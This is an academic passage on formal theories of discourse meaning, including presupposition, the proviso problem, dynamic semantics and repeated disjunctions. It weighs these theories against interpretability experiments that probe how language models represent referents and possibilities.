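Most semanticists who keep Heim's rules treat the stronger conclusion as an extra inference. It would be strange to know that Theo has a wife if he hates sonnets without simply knowing that he has a wife, so the hearer assumes that the speaker knows this. The conditional about the diver makes sense by itself, so the hearer needn't go further. In a common version of this reply, the hearer draws the stronger conclusion p from "If A, then p" when A makes little difference to how likely p is:

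Pr(p | A) ≈ Pr(p)

Mandelkern (2016), in *A note on the architecture of presupposition*, tests this reply with a detective who says, "We don't know where Susie is, or even whether she's still alive." If the detective adds, "If there are bloodstains in the room, then Susie's murderer did a sloppy job", the addition sounds wrong because it presupposes that somebody murdered Susie. The weaker presupposition, that somebody murdered her if there are bloodstains, would be sensible and avoid the contradiction. If hearers were only trying to make sense of the speaker, they should accept the weaker presupposition.

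But in other cases they can settle for the weaker presupposition. An analyst who has just admitted not knowing whether Ukraine has a king can still say, "If the royalists have won, we must contact the new king." Any solution has to explain why the king example differs from the murderer example.

Geurts reports another objection, from Rob van der Sandt, based on pronouns. "Mark was decapitated but even so it kept smiling" is odd, even though we can infer that Mark had a head. Pronouns generally can't refer to something whose existence we have only inferred. Yet "If Theo hates sonnets then his wife does so too" can continue with "But anyway, she is very fond of elegies". This suggests that the wife has a discourse referent, just as she would if the text had mentioned her outright.

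Van der Sandt's version of discourse representation theory builds this in. It treats a presupposition like a pronoun that looks for an antecedent in an accessible box. "His wife" finds one in "If Theo has a wife", so the presupposition goes no further. The sonnet sentence has no antecedent for her, so the reader adds one, preferably in the outermost box:

[x, y : Theo(x), wife-of(y,x), [ : hates-sonnets(x)] ⇒ [ : hates-sonnets(y)]]

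This gives the unconditional conclusion directly. For the diver, the reader can put the wetsuit in the "then" box instead. Singh objects that the theory also allows readings nobody seems to get. For example, it allows "If John flies to Toronto, he'll bring his wetsuit" to mean "If John flies to Toronto and has a wetsuit, he will bring it". Also, once the wife is in the box, nothing marks her as presupposed rather than asserted, yet a hearer who objects "No, that's false!" can't mean only that Theo has no wife.

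Another option is to keep local contexts but change their role. Mandelkern (2016), in *Dissatisfaction theory*, proposes that a presupposition survives in full unless its local context already guarantees it. "Theo hates sonnets" doesn't guarantee that he has a wife, so the whole sentence conveys that he has one. The sentence about the diver gets the conditional reading only if the context already establishes that Theo has a wetsuit if he dives. Winter (2021), in *Karttunen logic for presupposition projection*, also avoids the problem by distinguishing what a sentence presupposes from what a context must contain for the sentence to be acceptable. *Projection or admittance?* develops the same distinction in a logic with three truth values.

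### Do models side with the theory or with people?

*Do Language Models Know Theo Has a Wife?* (Azin, Dumitrescu and colleagues, 2026) turns the proviso problem into a classification task. A model reads a sentence such as "If Theo hates sonnets, so does his wife" and must decide whether "Theo has a wife" follows. The label based on human judgements is "entailment", meaning that it follows, and the label based on Heim-style theories is "neutral".

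The researchers built the dataset of about 8,500 items by modifying 900 sentences from an earlier collection. The presuppositions come from possessives ("his wife") or the word "again". The four models were RoBERTa and DeBERTa, encoders already trained to classify pairs of sentences this way, and small versions of Llama and Gemma with about a billion parameters each.

On the original 900 sentences, RoBERTa and DeBERTa agreed with the human labels 100% of the time and with the theory's labels 0% of the time. Llama agreed with the human labels 74% to 86% of the time, depending on the sentence type, and Gemma did badly.

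The perfect scores are weaker evidence than they seem, because all 900 items have the same human label and the same theory label. A model that always answered "entailment" would get the same result. The labels are also debatable. The study labels "John has a wetsuit" as following from the sentence about the scuba diver, but Geurts and Singh both find the conditional reading more natural there.

A better test changed the sentences so that the conclusion no longer followed. "If Nadia attends the conference, she'll never watch Titanic again" doesn't imply that Nadia has seen *Star Wars*. Without further training, the models correctly answered "neutral" for only 24% to 52% of such items. After the researchers fine-tuned them on the earlier collection, the results were mostly worse:

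| Altered items | Percentage correct after fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| "Again" | Below 4% for all four models |
| Possessive, related "if" clause | 22% for RoBERTa, below 15% for the others |
| Possessive, unrelated "if" clause | Over 80% for Llama, over 35% for RoBERTa and Gemma, 0% for DeBERTa |

A model that worked out what "again" presupposes would not confuse *Titanic* with *Star Wars*. These models had apparently learned that the correct answer for sentences with this structure is usually "entailment".

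The earlier collection shows how much the choice of model matters. In *Let's CONFER*, Azin, Dumitrescu and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o whether the presupposition had to be true when the "if" clause was unrelated to it. GPT-4o gave the human answer for 54% of the possessives and 35% of the sentences with "again", while Llama 3 8B did so for only 12% and 3%. The much smaller Llama in the later study is unlikely to have understood presuppositions better. It may have been more inclined to answer "entailment". Asking whether something *must* be true could also have pushed GPT-4o towards the cautious answer, which is the answer the theory predicts.

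The 2026 study did look inside the models, using *integrated gradients*, a method that estimates how much each word contributes to an answer. For RoBERTa, the words that trigger the presupposition, such as "his wife", had 11 to 17 times the average influence. For DeBERTa, they had less than the average, yet both models were at least 99% accurate on these sentences. The researchers also measured attention between phrases, but they didn't change any activations to test the effect. Neither measurement can show whether a model has a local context in which Theo is married.

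### Ratings by people and models

Because yes-or-no labels don't show how confident people are, Azin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Presupposition and Reasoning in Conditionals*, asked 120 people to read sentences such as "If Jack is a scuba diver, he will bring his wetsuit" and rate from 0 to 7 how likely it was that Jack had a wetsuit. Each of 30 presuppositions appeared with a relevant, a somewhat relevant and an irrelevant "if" clause, making 90 sentences. A separate group had rated how likely the presupposed facts were. Half the participants also got a background detail, such as the city Jack was from.

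GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B rated the same sentences. The table gives the ratings without background details. The figures for people are sums of coefficients from the study's regression, and those for the models are averages over all the presuppositions.

| | Relevant "if" clause | Somewhat relevant | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, likely facts (a smartphone) | 5.34 | 5.28 | 4.98 |
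| People, moderately likely facts (a brother) | 5.43 | 5.17 | 4.50 |
| People, unlikely facts (a wetsuit) | 4.99 | 4.70 | 3.90 |
| GPT-5 | 5.83 | 5.93 | 6.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.60 | 6.53 | 6.93 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.60 | 4.83 | 5.17 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 6.37 | 6.20 | 6.03 |

If hearers drop the condition when the "if" clause is irrelevant, they should be more confident about the presupposition in the last column. GPT-5 and Gemini were, but people were less confident. People may have found "If Sara likes coffee, she will forget her wetsuit" so odd that they relied on how many people own wetsuits. Likelihood ratings reflect both this background knowledge and what the sentence presupposes, so they don't measure either separately.

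This makes it difficult to say which model did best. Qwen's ratings correlated most strongly with people's, at 0.25 without the background details and 0.38 with them. Llama's were closest to people's on average, differing by 1.14 points. GPT-5's did not correlate significantly with people's in either condition. The study criticises GPT-5 for giving a 6 both to the diver's wetsuit and to that of somebody who merely likes coffee. But semanticists' usual reply to the proviso problem predicts a high rating for the coffee drinker. On that reply, the rating for the diver is more doubtful, since nobody has said that Jack dives.

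The models also had to write out their reasoning, and Claude Haiku checked it against 52 or 59 yes-or-no questions based on semantic and pragmatic theory. With background details, GPT-5 met 63% of the criteria and Gemini 61%, compared with 41% for Llama and 39% for Qwen. So the models whose ratings were closest to people's gave the explanations that met the fewest criteria. Two linguistics students who checked a sample agreed with Claude's judgments about 79% of the time. As Azin and colleagues acknowledge, the larger models may just be better at putting reasons into words, and a written explanation needn't describe how a model reached its answer.

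Neither 2026 study, then, shows that models use local contexts. The sixth prediction could be tested with a probe trained on plain statements to detect whether a text treats Theo's marriage as a fact. It should give these results:

| Sentence | At the last word | After the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| If Theo has a wife, she is happy. | Married | Open |
| If Theo hates sonnets, so does his wife. | Married | Married, if the model agrees with people |
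| If Theo wants a wife, he is unhappy. | Open | Open |

The last sentence controls for a probe that merely detects the word "wife". Patching could then distinguish between the replies to the proviso problem. If the model has added the wife to its main record, as in van der Sandt's theory, it should still represent Theo as having a wife after we remove the information that he hates sonnets. If it has stored only the conditional, removing that information should remove the wife too.

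### A repetition that isn't redundant

Researchers have come closer to setting a formal analysis beside an internal one with the word "or". "She will go to France or Spain, or perhaps to Germany or France" sounds redundant, because the second "France" adds no new country. In logic, A ∨ B ∨ C ∨ A is equivalent to A ∨ B ∨ C. But the sentence is fine after this one:

> Mary will study philosophy in France or Spain, or mathematics in Germany or France.

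In 2024, Mandelkern proposed that the explanation lies in the meaning of "or". Boguraev, Yao and Mahowald (2026), in *France or Spain or Germany or France*, summarise the analysis as follows:

p or q = (p ∨ q) ∧ ◇p ∧ ◇q

The symbol ◇ means "it is possible that". So "France or Spain" means that Mary will go to one of the two and that each is possible. What counts as possible depends on the context, and the two halves of the sentence can use different sets of possibilities. For the first half, the relevant possibilities are those where Mary studies philosophy. For the second, they are those where she studies mathematics:

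- France or Spain: (F ∨ S) ∧ ◇₁F ∧ ◇₁S
- Germany or France: (G ∨ F) ∧ ◇₂G ∧ ◇₂F

The second "France" contributes ◇₂F, the information that France is possible if she studies mathematics, which nothing else in the sentence provides. Without the context, there is only one set of possibilities, so the repetition adds no information.

Boguraev and colleagues first tested whether people respond to the contrast. Participants read a context and completed a sentence like "I will relocate to France or Germany or Italy or". When the context linked France to two different situations, such as early and later life, 72.3% wrote "France" again. When the context was a plain list that mentioned France twice, 28.2% did. These figures count only each person's first answer, because the first text they read strongly influenced their response to the second.

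The difference is large, but the plain list lacks both the word "or" and the two situations, so we can't tell which of them matters. The main texts also had a linking passage in which a friend asks about the possible places. When a follow-up experiment left out this passage, the rate fell to a little over half.

Boguraev and colleagues then tested 12 models: seven sizes of Pythia, four of GPT-2, and Llama 2 7B. Most models with more than about 400 million parameters repeated the country after the right kind of context but not after the list. The smallest Pythia tended to repeat the latest country after the list, as in "Germany or Germany".

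The models were more likely to repeat "France" if the context had also said "Germany or France" than if it had said "France or Germany". People showed no significant effect of word order, though their answers were noisy. Mandelkern's analysis predicts no effect, since "p or q" and "q or p" carry the same possibilities. On this point, it fits people better than it fits models.

### How the models tell the two mentions apart

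Boguraev and colleagues tested whether a model distinguishes two mentions of the same word by patching activations in three-sentence texts. In one example, the first sentence says that Maria will go to France or Spain for physics, or to Germany or France for math. The second lists the countries again without mentioning physics or math: "She will go to France or Spain or Germany or France." The third breaks off after "She will go to France", so it could continue with "for physics" or "for math". The researchers copied the vector at one of the two mentions of France in the second sentence to the last "France". The vector from the first mention made "for physics" more likely, and the vector from the second made "for math" more likely. This worked across a wide range of models. Since the word was the same each time, the vectors must have contained different information about the context.

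In the actual test items, the first pair was ordered "Spain or France". A decoder given only "She will go to France" can't determine which France comes first, whereas "Spain or" shows that it is the one for physics.

The models therefore separate the two mentions in the nouns' vectors, while Mandelkern's analysis separates them in the meaning of "or". Boguraev and colleagues present the two accounts as complementary and think both can describe the same phenomenon, one in symbols and the other in activations. They didn't set out to confirm or refute Mandelkern's analysis.

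However, a simpler explanation that doesn't involve possibilities fits the patching experiment equally well. If each occurrence of "France" has a binding tag that links it to physics or mathematics, like the tags that link people to cities, copying the vector would have the same effect. The same patch might well work in "Maria went to France for physics and to France for math", which has no "or" and presents no alternatives. Boguraev and colleagues expect the mechanism to be more general than "or", and leave open whether the vectors encode anything like Mandelkern's possibilities.

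It is also unclear whether this information causes a model to repeat "France". The patch changed what came after the country, not the choice of country. To study that choice, the researchers examined *induction heads*, attention heads that match the current pattern to an earlier copy and make whatever followed that copy more likely to come next. After "Germany or", such a head attends to the "France" that followed an earlier "Germany or". In Llama 2 7B, nine of these heads attended strongly to the second "France" in the context sentence, but not to the repeated country in the list.

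This explains the effect of word order, because "France or Germany" contains no "Germany or" for the heads to match. But the plain list contains no "Germany or" either, so copying alone could produce much of the difference between the two contexts, even in a model that had never connected France with mathematics. The researchers measured where the heads attended but didn't disable them, so the evidence for their role is weaker than the evidence from patching.

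A control text that included the words "Germany or France" but gave Mary only one purpose for going would help distinguish copying from understanding. A further test could patch the vector at "or". If the models store something like Mandelkern's possibilities there, the patch should change which countries they treat as possible for each subject, even when the vectors at the country names stay the same.

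## Where do the formal theories mislead the search?

The six predictions all came from theories of discourse meaning, and so did some of the sentences and labels that researchers used to test them. Researchers who start from a theory may credit it with a result that competing theories also predict, overlook signals it doesn't describe, or build its structure into the experiment without noticing.

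### Pronouns don't prove that meanings are dynamic

*Witnesses* (Mandelkern 2023) gives a short example of the contrast that motivates the dynamic theories. "Sue has a child. She is at boarding school" is naturally about the child, while "Sue is a parent. She is at boarding school" sounds as if Sue is at school. "Sue has a child" and "Sue is a parent" have the same truth conditions, but in file change semantics only the first adds a card for the child. Several rival theories explain such contrasts without treating a sentence's meaning as a change to the context.

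One family of rivals, the *e-type* theories, treats pronouns as short for descriptions. After "A farmer owns a donkey", "it" means "the donkey he owns". But "the" normally implies that there is only one, which seems wrong for Adam, who owns both Dot and Elsa. Many of these theories therefore use *situations*, which are small parts of a world. The donkey sentence then means that in every smallest situation where a farmer owns a donkey, the farmer feeds the donkey. Adam and Dot are in one such situation and Adam and Elsa are in another, so each has only one donkey. The sentence is false on the farm because Adam doesn't feed Elsa, as it is in Kamp's theory.

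Accounts that treat pronouns as descriptions have trouble with "If a bishop meets another bishop, he blesses him", because both bishops fit "the bishop who meets a bishop". Mandelkern adds that "she" can easily refer to the other twin after "Sue has a twin" but not after "Sue is a twin", though both sentences bring the same relationship to mind.

Karen Lewis keeps discourse referents but explains them, like the limits on pronouns, through general principles of cooperation. Lewis, in *Do we need dynamic semantics?*, accepts that contexts look much as dynamic semanticists describe them, but denies that the updates belong to the meanings of words. Lewis's handbook article *Dynamic Semantics* gives the reasoning for "Bryan owns a bicycle":

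1. The speaker has asserted that something exists.
2. To discuss an entity already under discussion, the speaker could have used a name or a pronoun, so the bicycle must be new.
3. Mentioning something new makes the hearer expect to hear more about it, so the hearer adds a discourse referent.

On Lewis's account, "It is grey" is a bad continuation of "Bryan is a bicycle-owner" because that sentence gives the hearer much less reason to expect more about the bicycle than "Bryan owns a bicycle" does. This account suits language models, since their training rewards them for predicting what a text will mention next. If a model had a stronger signal for the bicycle after "Bryan owns a bicycle" than after "Bryan is a bicycle-owner", that would support Lewis's account at least as well as Heim's.

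Defenders of dynamic semantics can cite sentences like "If a nun owns a book, she reads it", where "she" needs a referent before the speaker has asserted anything. Lewis concedes that such cases are a deeper challenge. One static reply is that the speaker has already *supposed* the "if" part, which temporarily changes the context. Critics say this reply doesn't cover enough cases.

Mandelkern's own theory keeps classical truth conditions and adds a second kind of requirement, a *bound*. The bound on "There is a donkey", with the variable x, is that if there are any donkeys, x must stand for one. The context starts with every pair of an assignment g and a world w. A sentence keeps the pairs where it is true and its bound holds:

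| Pair ⟨g, w⟩ | "There is a donkey" | "There is no donkey" |
|---|---|---|
| w has donkeys, and g(x) is one of them | Kept | Removed |
| w has donkeys, but g(x) is a horse | Removed | Removed |
| w has no donkeys | Removed | Kept |

After the first sentence, x is a donkey in every remaining pair, so "it" has something to refer to. Negation reverses the truth of a sentence but does not change its bound, so "It is not true that there is no donkey" gives the same result as "There is a donkey". Mandelkern's theory therefore handles double negation correctly, unlike the basic versions of the three dynamic theories.

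Mandelkern acknowledges a "deep similarity" to Heim's files and leaves open whether the theory counts as dynamic.

### How dynamic is a dynamic system?

According to a result by the logician Johan van Benthem, an update amounts to adding an ordinary proposition exactly when it only removes possibilities and gives the same result whether we update the possibilities one at a time or all together. Introducing a referent in dynamic predicate logic fails the first condition because it creates new assignments.

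Daniel Rothschild and Seth Yalcin generalised this approach. They ask whether we could redescribe the states of a conversation so that each sentence merely adds a proposition, and distinguish two standards:

- A system is *strongly static* if each sentence can add the same proposition in every context. This is possible exactly when repeating a sentence changes nothing and the order of sentences never matters.
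- A system is *weakly static* if the proposition may depend on the context. This is possible exactly when no series of sentences leads from one state to a different one and back again.

By these standards, Heim's theory isn't strongly static, because "he" can refer to the farmer in "A farmer came in. He sat down" but not when the sentences are reversed. It is weakly static, because sentences only add cards and remove possibilities, so once a file changes, it never returns to an earlier state. Dynamic predicate logic isn't even weakly static. If "There is a farmer called Adam" and "There is a farmer called Bert" both use the variable x, alternating them switches x back and forth between Adam and Bert.

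The weaker standard is too easy for a decoder to meet. Each new token adds vectors and leaves the earlier ones unchanged, so the model's total state never repeats as long as the whole text fits in the context. Every decoder is therefore weakly static, even one that cannot interpret pronouns at all.

A model's inferences wouldn't settle the matter either, because a model could draw only classical conclusions from a text and still update its state in a non-classical way. The logicians Bonnay and Westerståhl compared their results with Rothschild and Yalcin's and found that classical logical consequence requires less of a system than classical updates do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy goes further and holds that the question whether meaning is intrinsically dynamic has no empirical answer.

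Finding discourse referents in a model wouldn't favour Heim over Lewis or Mandelkern, because in all three theories the context includes a record of entities. Testing whether a pronoun retrieves an index or a description would be more informative. The experiments with long lists suggest that models can do both, since the models use an order index together with a search for the relevant word.

### Graded signals and exact rules

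In the classic theories, a referent is either accessible or not, and a possibility is either open or ruled out. Models' internal states are less clear-cut. Their order index becomes less precise in the middle of a long list and weaker after thousands of words of filler.

The components that use the index seem to vary with position too. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, looked for *circuits*, small sets of connections within a model that are enough to reproduce its behaviour on a task. They scored each circuit from 0 (no better than disabling it) to 1 (matching the full model). In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found with questions about the first entity in a list scored 0.93 on such questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. The further apart two positions were, the fewer connections their circuits shared. A program that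 treated x₁ and x₈ alike would presumably use the same parts for both.

A model could match a theory approximately, but it is hard to tell how from a single percentage. Suppose a model agrees with Kamp's rules on 95% of texts. If the errors are scattered and become more common as texts get longer, the model may be following the rules with a limited memory. If all the errors involve double negation, it follows a different rule that suits English better. Small errors can also build up. If a model updates its state correctly 98% of the time and never repairs a mistake, then after twenty sentences it will have the right state only about 67% of the time (0.98²⁰).

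The best defence of an exact theory is that computers are also built from imprecise parts. The voltage in a memory chip varies continuously, but the chip treats everything above a threshold as a 1, so a programmer can ignore the variation. There is some evidence of thresholds in language models. Feng and Steinhardt's artificial tags worked as long as they were far enough apart, and Dai and colleagues could sometimes move an order index slightly without changing the answer. The defence is weaker for long lists, where a model is especially likely to confuse neighbouring items, and a theory that ignored this would make the wrong predictions.

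Causal tests are harder to interpret when a model has redundant mechanisms. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that models have some forms of understanding, but that their "parallel mechanisms" make these radically different from human understanding. In the theory, a discourse referent is a single object, so removing it should make a later pronoun uninterpretable. But if a model also searches for the name and repeats recent pronouns, removing its index for the referent may change nothing, and researchers could wrongly conclude that the index plays no part.

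The classic theories leave out salience, which is how prominent an entity is to the listener. Paperno (2026), in *Frege in the (Residual) Stream*, discusses a six-level scale proposed by the linguists Gundel, Hedberg and Zacharski in 1993, on which different expressions signal different levels of salience. "It" is for an entity in focus, "that dog" for a familiar one, and "a dog" requires only that the listener know what a dog is. The linguist Mira Ariel favours a continuous scale. Heim's rule distinguishes only new entities from familiar ones, so a probe trained on those two labels can't show whether a model has two levels, six or a continuum. Paperno suggests that the geometry of a model's activations could help settle the question.

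The theories also leave out probability. After "The coin is in Box 1 or Box 2, almost certainly Box 1", an information state contains the same two possibilities as it would without the last four words. A language model that has to predict the next sentence should care about the difference. One remedy is to give each possibility w a probability and update it by the usual rule:

P(w | φ) = P(w) / P(φ) if φ is true in w, and 0 otherwise

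This rule eliminates the same possibilities as Heim's update for a simple sentence. The older theory therefore correctly identifies which possibilities have zero probability, but it doesn't represent how probable the others are. A probe trained to separate "settled" from "open" would label a coin's location "open" whether the coin was 99% or 1% likely to be in Box 1.

### When the dataset decides the answer

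Many of the binding experiments used lists such as "The key is in Box D, the rose is in Box C". Each clause pairs one object with its own box, so the second object, the second box and the second clause always go together, and a signal that tracks any of them will look like an index for the entity. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used lists of twenty pairs and found other signals that were not apparent in lists of two or three.

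Rai and colleagues demonstrated how a method that looks for one mechanism can return one even when there are two. They mixed arithmetic problems with questions about objects in boxes, in equal numbers, and ran a standard search for a single circuit in Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives each circuit's score on the same scale, where negative values are possible:

| Texts used to find the circuit | Score on arithmetic | Score on boxes |
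|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuits for the separate tasks were nearly useless on each other's questions, but the combined circuit did well on both. It was mostly a mixture of their parts, with only 2% of its connections absent from both. Someone who didn't know this could easily have mistaken it for one general mechanism.

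The same problem can arise within a single task. Rai and colleagues varied the wording, difficulty or subject matter of four tasks and compared pairs of variants. In 43 of 136 pairs, each variant's circuit also worked on the other variant. In 86 pairs only one of the two circuits did, and in 7 neither did. For the task with boxes, both circuits worked on the other variant in 28 of 101 pairs. Reports of "the" binding mechanism should therefore specify the texts in which it was found.

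Labels can also hide alternative interpretations. Keshet and Abney discuss the sentence "Jerry doesn't own a car—they are too much of a hassle!" Here "they" refers to cars in general, so it doesn't need the negated phrase "a car" to introduce a referent. A dataset that labels every pronoun after a negated indefinite as unacceptable would count a model's correct interpretation as a violation.

A possible solution is to start without a theory. Rai and colleagues recorded how much each connection contributed to each answer, grouped texts with similar patterns, then looked for a circuit in each group. The method separated different tasks perfectly. It also mostly separated the variants in the seven pairs whose circuits didn't work on each other. For the remaining pairs, though, the groups were not consistently clearer than random ones. The researchers also chose the number of groups within a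 task in advance, so the method still relied on some assumptions.

*Sparse autoencoders* start with even fewer assumptions. They break activations into a large set of features, most of them inactive at any moment, and researchers work out what each one represents from the texts that activate it. Beckmann and Queloz describe a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet for the Golden Gate Bridge, which responds to descriptions in several languages and to pictures. When researchers amplified it, the model brought unrelated conversations back to the bridge. However, some features found by such methods may be statistical artefacts, and people can misinterpret others.

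A feature for the bridge is easy to recognise because the texts that activate it share an obvious subject. A feature for "the second entity introduced" would respond to Ben in one text and a rose in another, so a researcher who didn't know about discourse referents might dismiss it as noise. The method that looked for directions corresponding to words had a similar weakness, since it found hardly any information about who did what to whom. Theory-free searches are good at revealing that a supposedly single mechanism is several, but researchers still need a hypothesis to recognise an abstract mechanism.

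### Writing a DRS is not the same as using one

*Parsers* that translate text into discourse representation structures (DRSs) have become quite accurate. They learn from the Parallel Meaning Bank, a collection of texts with their DRSs. The usual score, from 0 to 100, measures how well the parser's DRS matches the correct one.

Most parsers generate the DRS as a sequence of symbols. The parser in *Scope-enhanced Compositional Semantic Parsing for DRT* (Yang, Groschwitz and colleagues, 2024) instead predicts a small piece of structure for each word, combines the pieces, and separately predicts which box each piece belongs in. Its output is always a well-formed DRS.

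Zhang, Meng and Bos (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Semantic Parsing*, compared it with fine-tuned language models on 1,195 test texts:

| Parser | Score | Ill-formed output |
|---|---|---|
| BART-large | 79.5 | 3.9% |
| ByT5-large | 87.4 | 4.8% |
| Yang and colleagues' parser | 87.1 | 0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 90.7 | 1.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B with dictionary definitions | 91.4 | 1.6% |

Gemma's ability to produce a DRS from text doesn't show that it uses one internally to understand the text. Language models do this task poorly without fine-tuning, and Gemma had trained on 9,560 worked examples, so it may have learned to write DRSs without having used them before. Scores also don't establish how a model produces its output, since ByT5 and Yang and colleagues' parser scored almost the same, although only the parser is designed to assemble its output from pieces.

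The score is a poor measure of how well a parser handles discourse. Parsers score points for choosing the right sense of each word, which is why dictionary definitions help. In one example, Mary goes birdwatching and sees "a hobby", which is a small falcon. Yang and colleagues' parser handles coreference, the links between expressions for the same entity, by marking the words that have such a link and then joining all the marked words together. This works properly only if the text has a single link. A parser with this crude method can nearly match ByT5, so the score must depend mostly on things other than coreference.

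The parsers that Zhang and colleagues tested depart from the original theory by writing DRSs without variables, to make the task easier for language models. When "she" refers to Mary, the output contains the number of places to count back. This number carries the same information as a shared variable x, but a model could learn to write it by pointing to an earlier word, without storing an entity.

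The parsers are fine-tuned on fewer than ten thousand examples, which is not many for learning the structure of English from scratch, so the pretrained models must already have much of the information that a DRS requires. To test whether they also organise it as a DRS does, one could swap the indexes of two people in a fine-tuned parser's activations, as Feng and Steinhardt did with their tags. If the parser uses referents, every later link to one person in its output should switch to the other.

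### Which specification should researchers use?

The theories have also kept changing, so researchers can end up probing for something that semanticists have already abandoned. For example, in a 1999 treatment of "might", Matthew Stone proposed that a pronoun's referent has to exist in every world the text leaves open. In 2024, Keshet and Abney argued that existence isn't enough. Besides the undecided election, they give the example of a killer whose hair is partly dark and partly white. After a remark that the killer may have left a hair in a certain car, "It is white" sounds wrong, although all of the killer's hairs exist. As in the election example, there may be nothing that fits the earlier description, "a hair the killer left in the car".

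Keshet and Abney's revision changes what to look for in a model. Kamp, Heim, and Groenendijk and Stokhof all let a pronoun pick up the value of a variable, while the revision lets it retrieve an earlier description and apply it again. For example, "Ana keeps her passport in a safe. Ben keeps it in a drawer" can mean that Ben keeps his own passport in a drawer. Retrieving the description "her passport" and applying it to Ben gives this reading, but retrieving only the index of Ana's passport puts her passport in the drawer. Swapping indexes in a model and then asking it whose passport is in the drawer could reveal which method it uses.

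Keshet and Abney's logic also translates directly into ordinary predicate logic with sets, so even the claim that these texts need a special dynamic logic is open to revision. But the basic contrast has been stable since Karttunen, and nobody has proposed that "He doesn't own a donkey. It is grey" is acceptable. An experiment on plain negation is therefore fairly safe from such revisions, but researchers who test "might" or double negation should state which version of the theory they used to label their examples.

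Since the 1980s, many psychologists have instead described readers as building a *situation model*, a representation of the events in a text that is separate from its wording. It includes where and when things happen, what causes them and what the characters want. Suppose that in one story a runner puts on a sweatshirt before jogging around a lake, and in another the runner takes it off first. The sweatshirt is equally accessible in the DRS of each story, but in a situation model it should stay more prominent when the runner is still wearing it. Some of the signals researchers find in box and story tasks may belong to a representation like this. But situation models are much less exact than DRSs about words like "every" and "not", so they are less useful for working out which pronouns a language model should reject.

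Paperno uses the philosopher Gottlob Frege's distinction between an expression's *reference*, the object it stands for, and its *sense*, the way it presents that object. "The morning star" and "the evening star" have the same reference, Venus, but different senses. Paperno identifies binding IDs with Heim's file cards and classes them with reference rather than sense.

To separate the two sides, Paperno, Yingjin Song and Albert Gatt asked models that process both images and text whether one object was to the left or right of another. Swapping the objects in the scene changes the facts and leaves the question alone. Swapping their roles in the question, from "Is the circle left of the square?" to "Is the square left of the circle?", does the reverse. The researchers found two signals that they could change separately:

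- A position signal stayed with each object when the roles changed. Editing it reversed the model's answer in as many as 75% to 94% of cases.
- A role signal distinguished the object in question from the one it was compared with. Disrupting it made the model less confident in the correct answer, more so than an equally large edit in an unrelated direction.

Strengthening the role signal also helped models give consistent answers about real photographs when the roles were reversed, but the gains ranged from 0.3 percentage points for one model to 13.1 for the language-model component of another.

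These results show that models can separate facts about an object from the way a question uses it, which a search for file cards alone might miss. Calling the role signal part of a Fregean sense is harder to justify. The signal marks which side of a comparison an object is on, whereas "the morning star" and "the evening star" differ in how they describe Venus. Paperno's proposed next experiment comes closer to testing for a sense. A red circle stays in the same place while a third object changes, so that sometimes "the circle" is enough to identify it and sometimes "the red circle" is needed. The referent stays the same, so any difference in the signal must come from the choice of description or from the changed surroundings.
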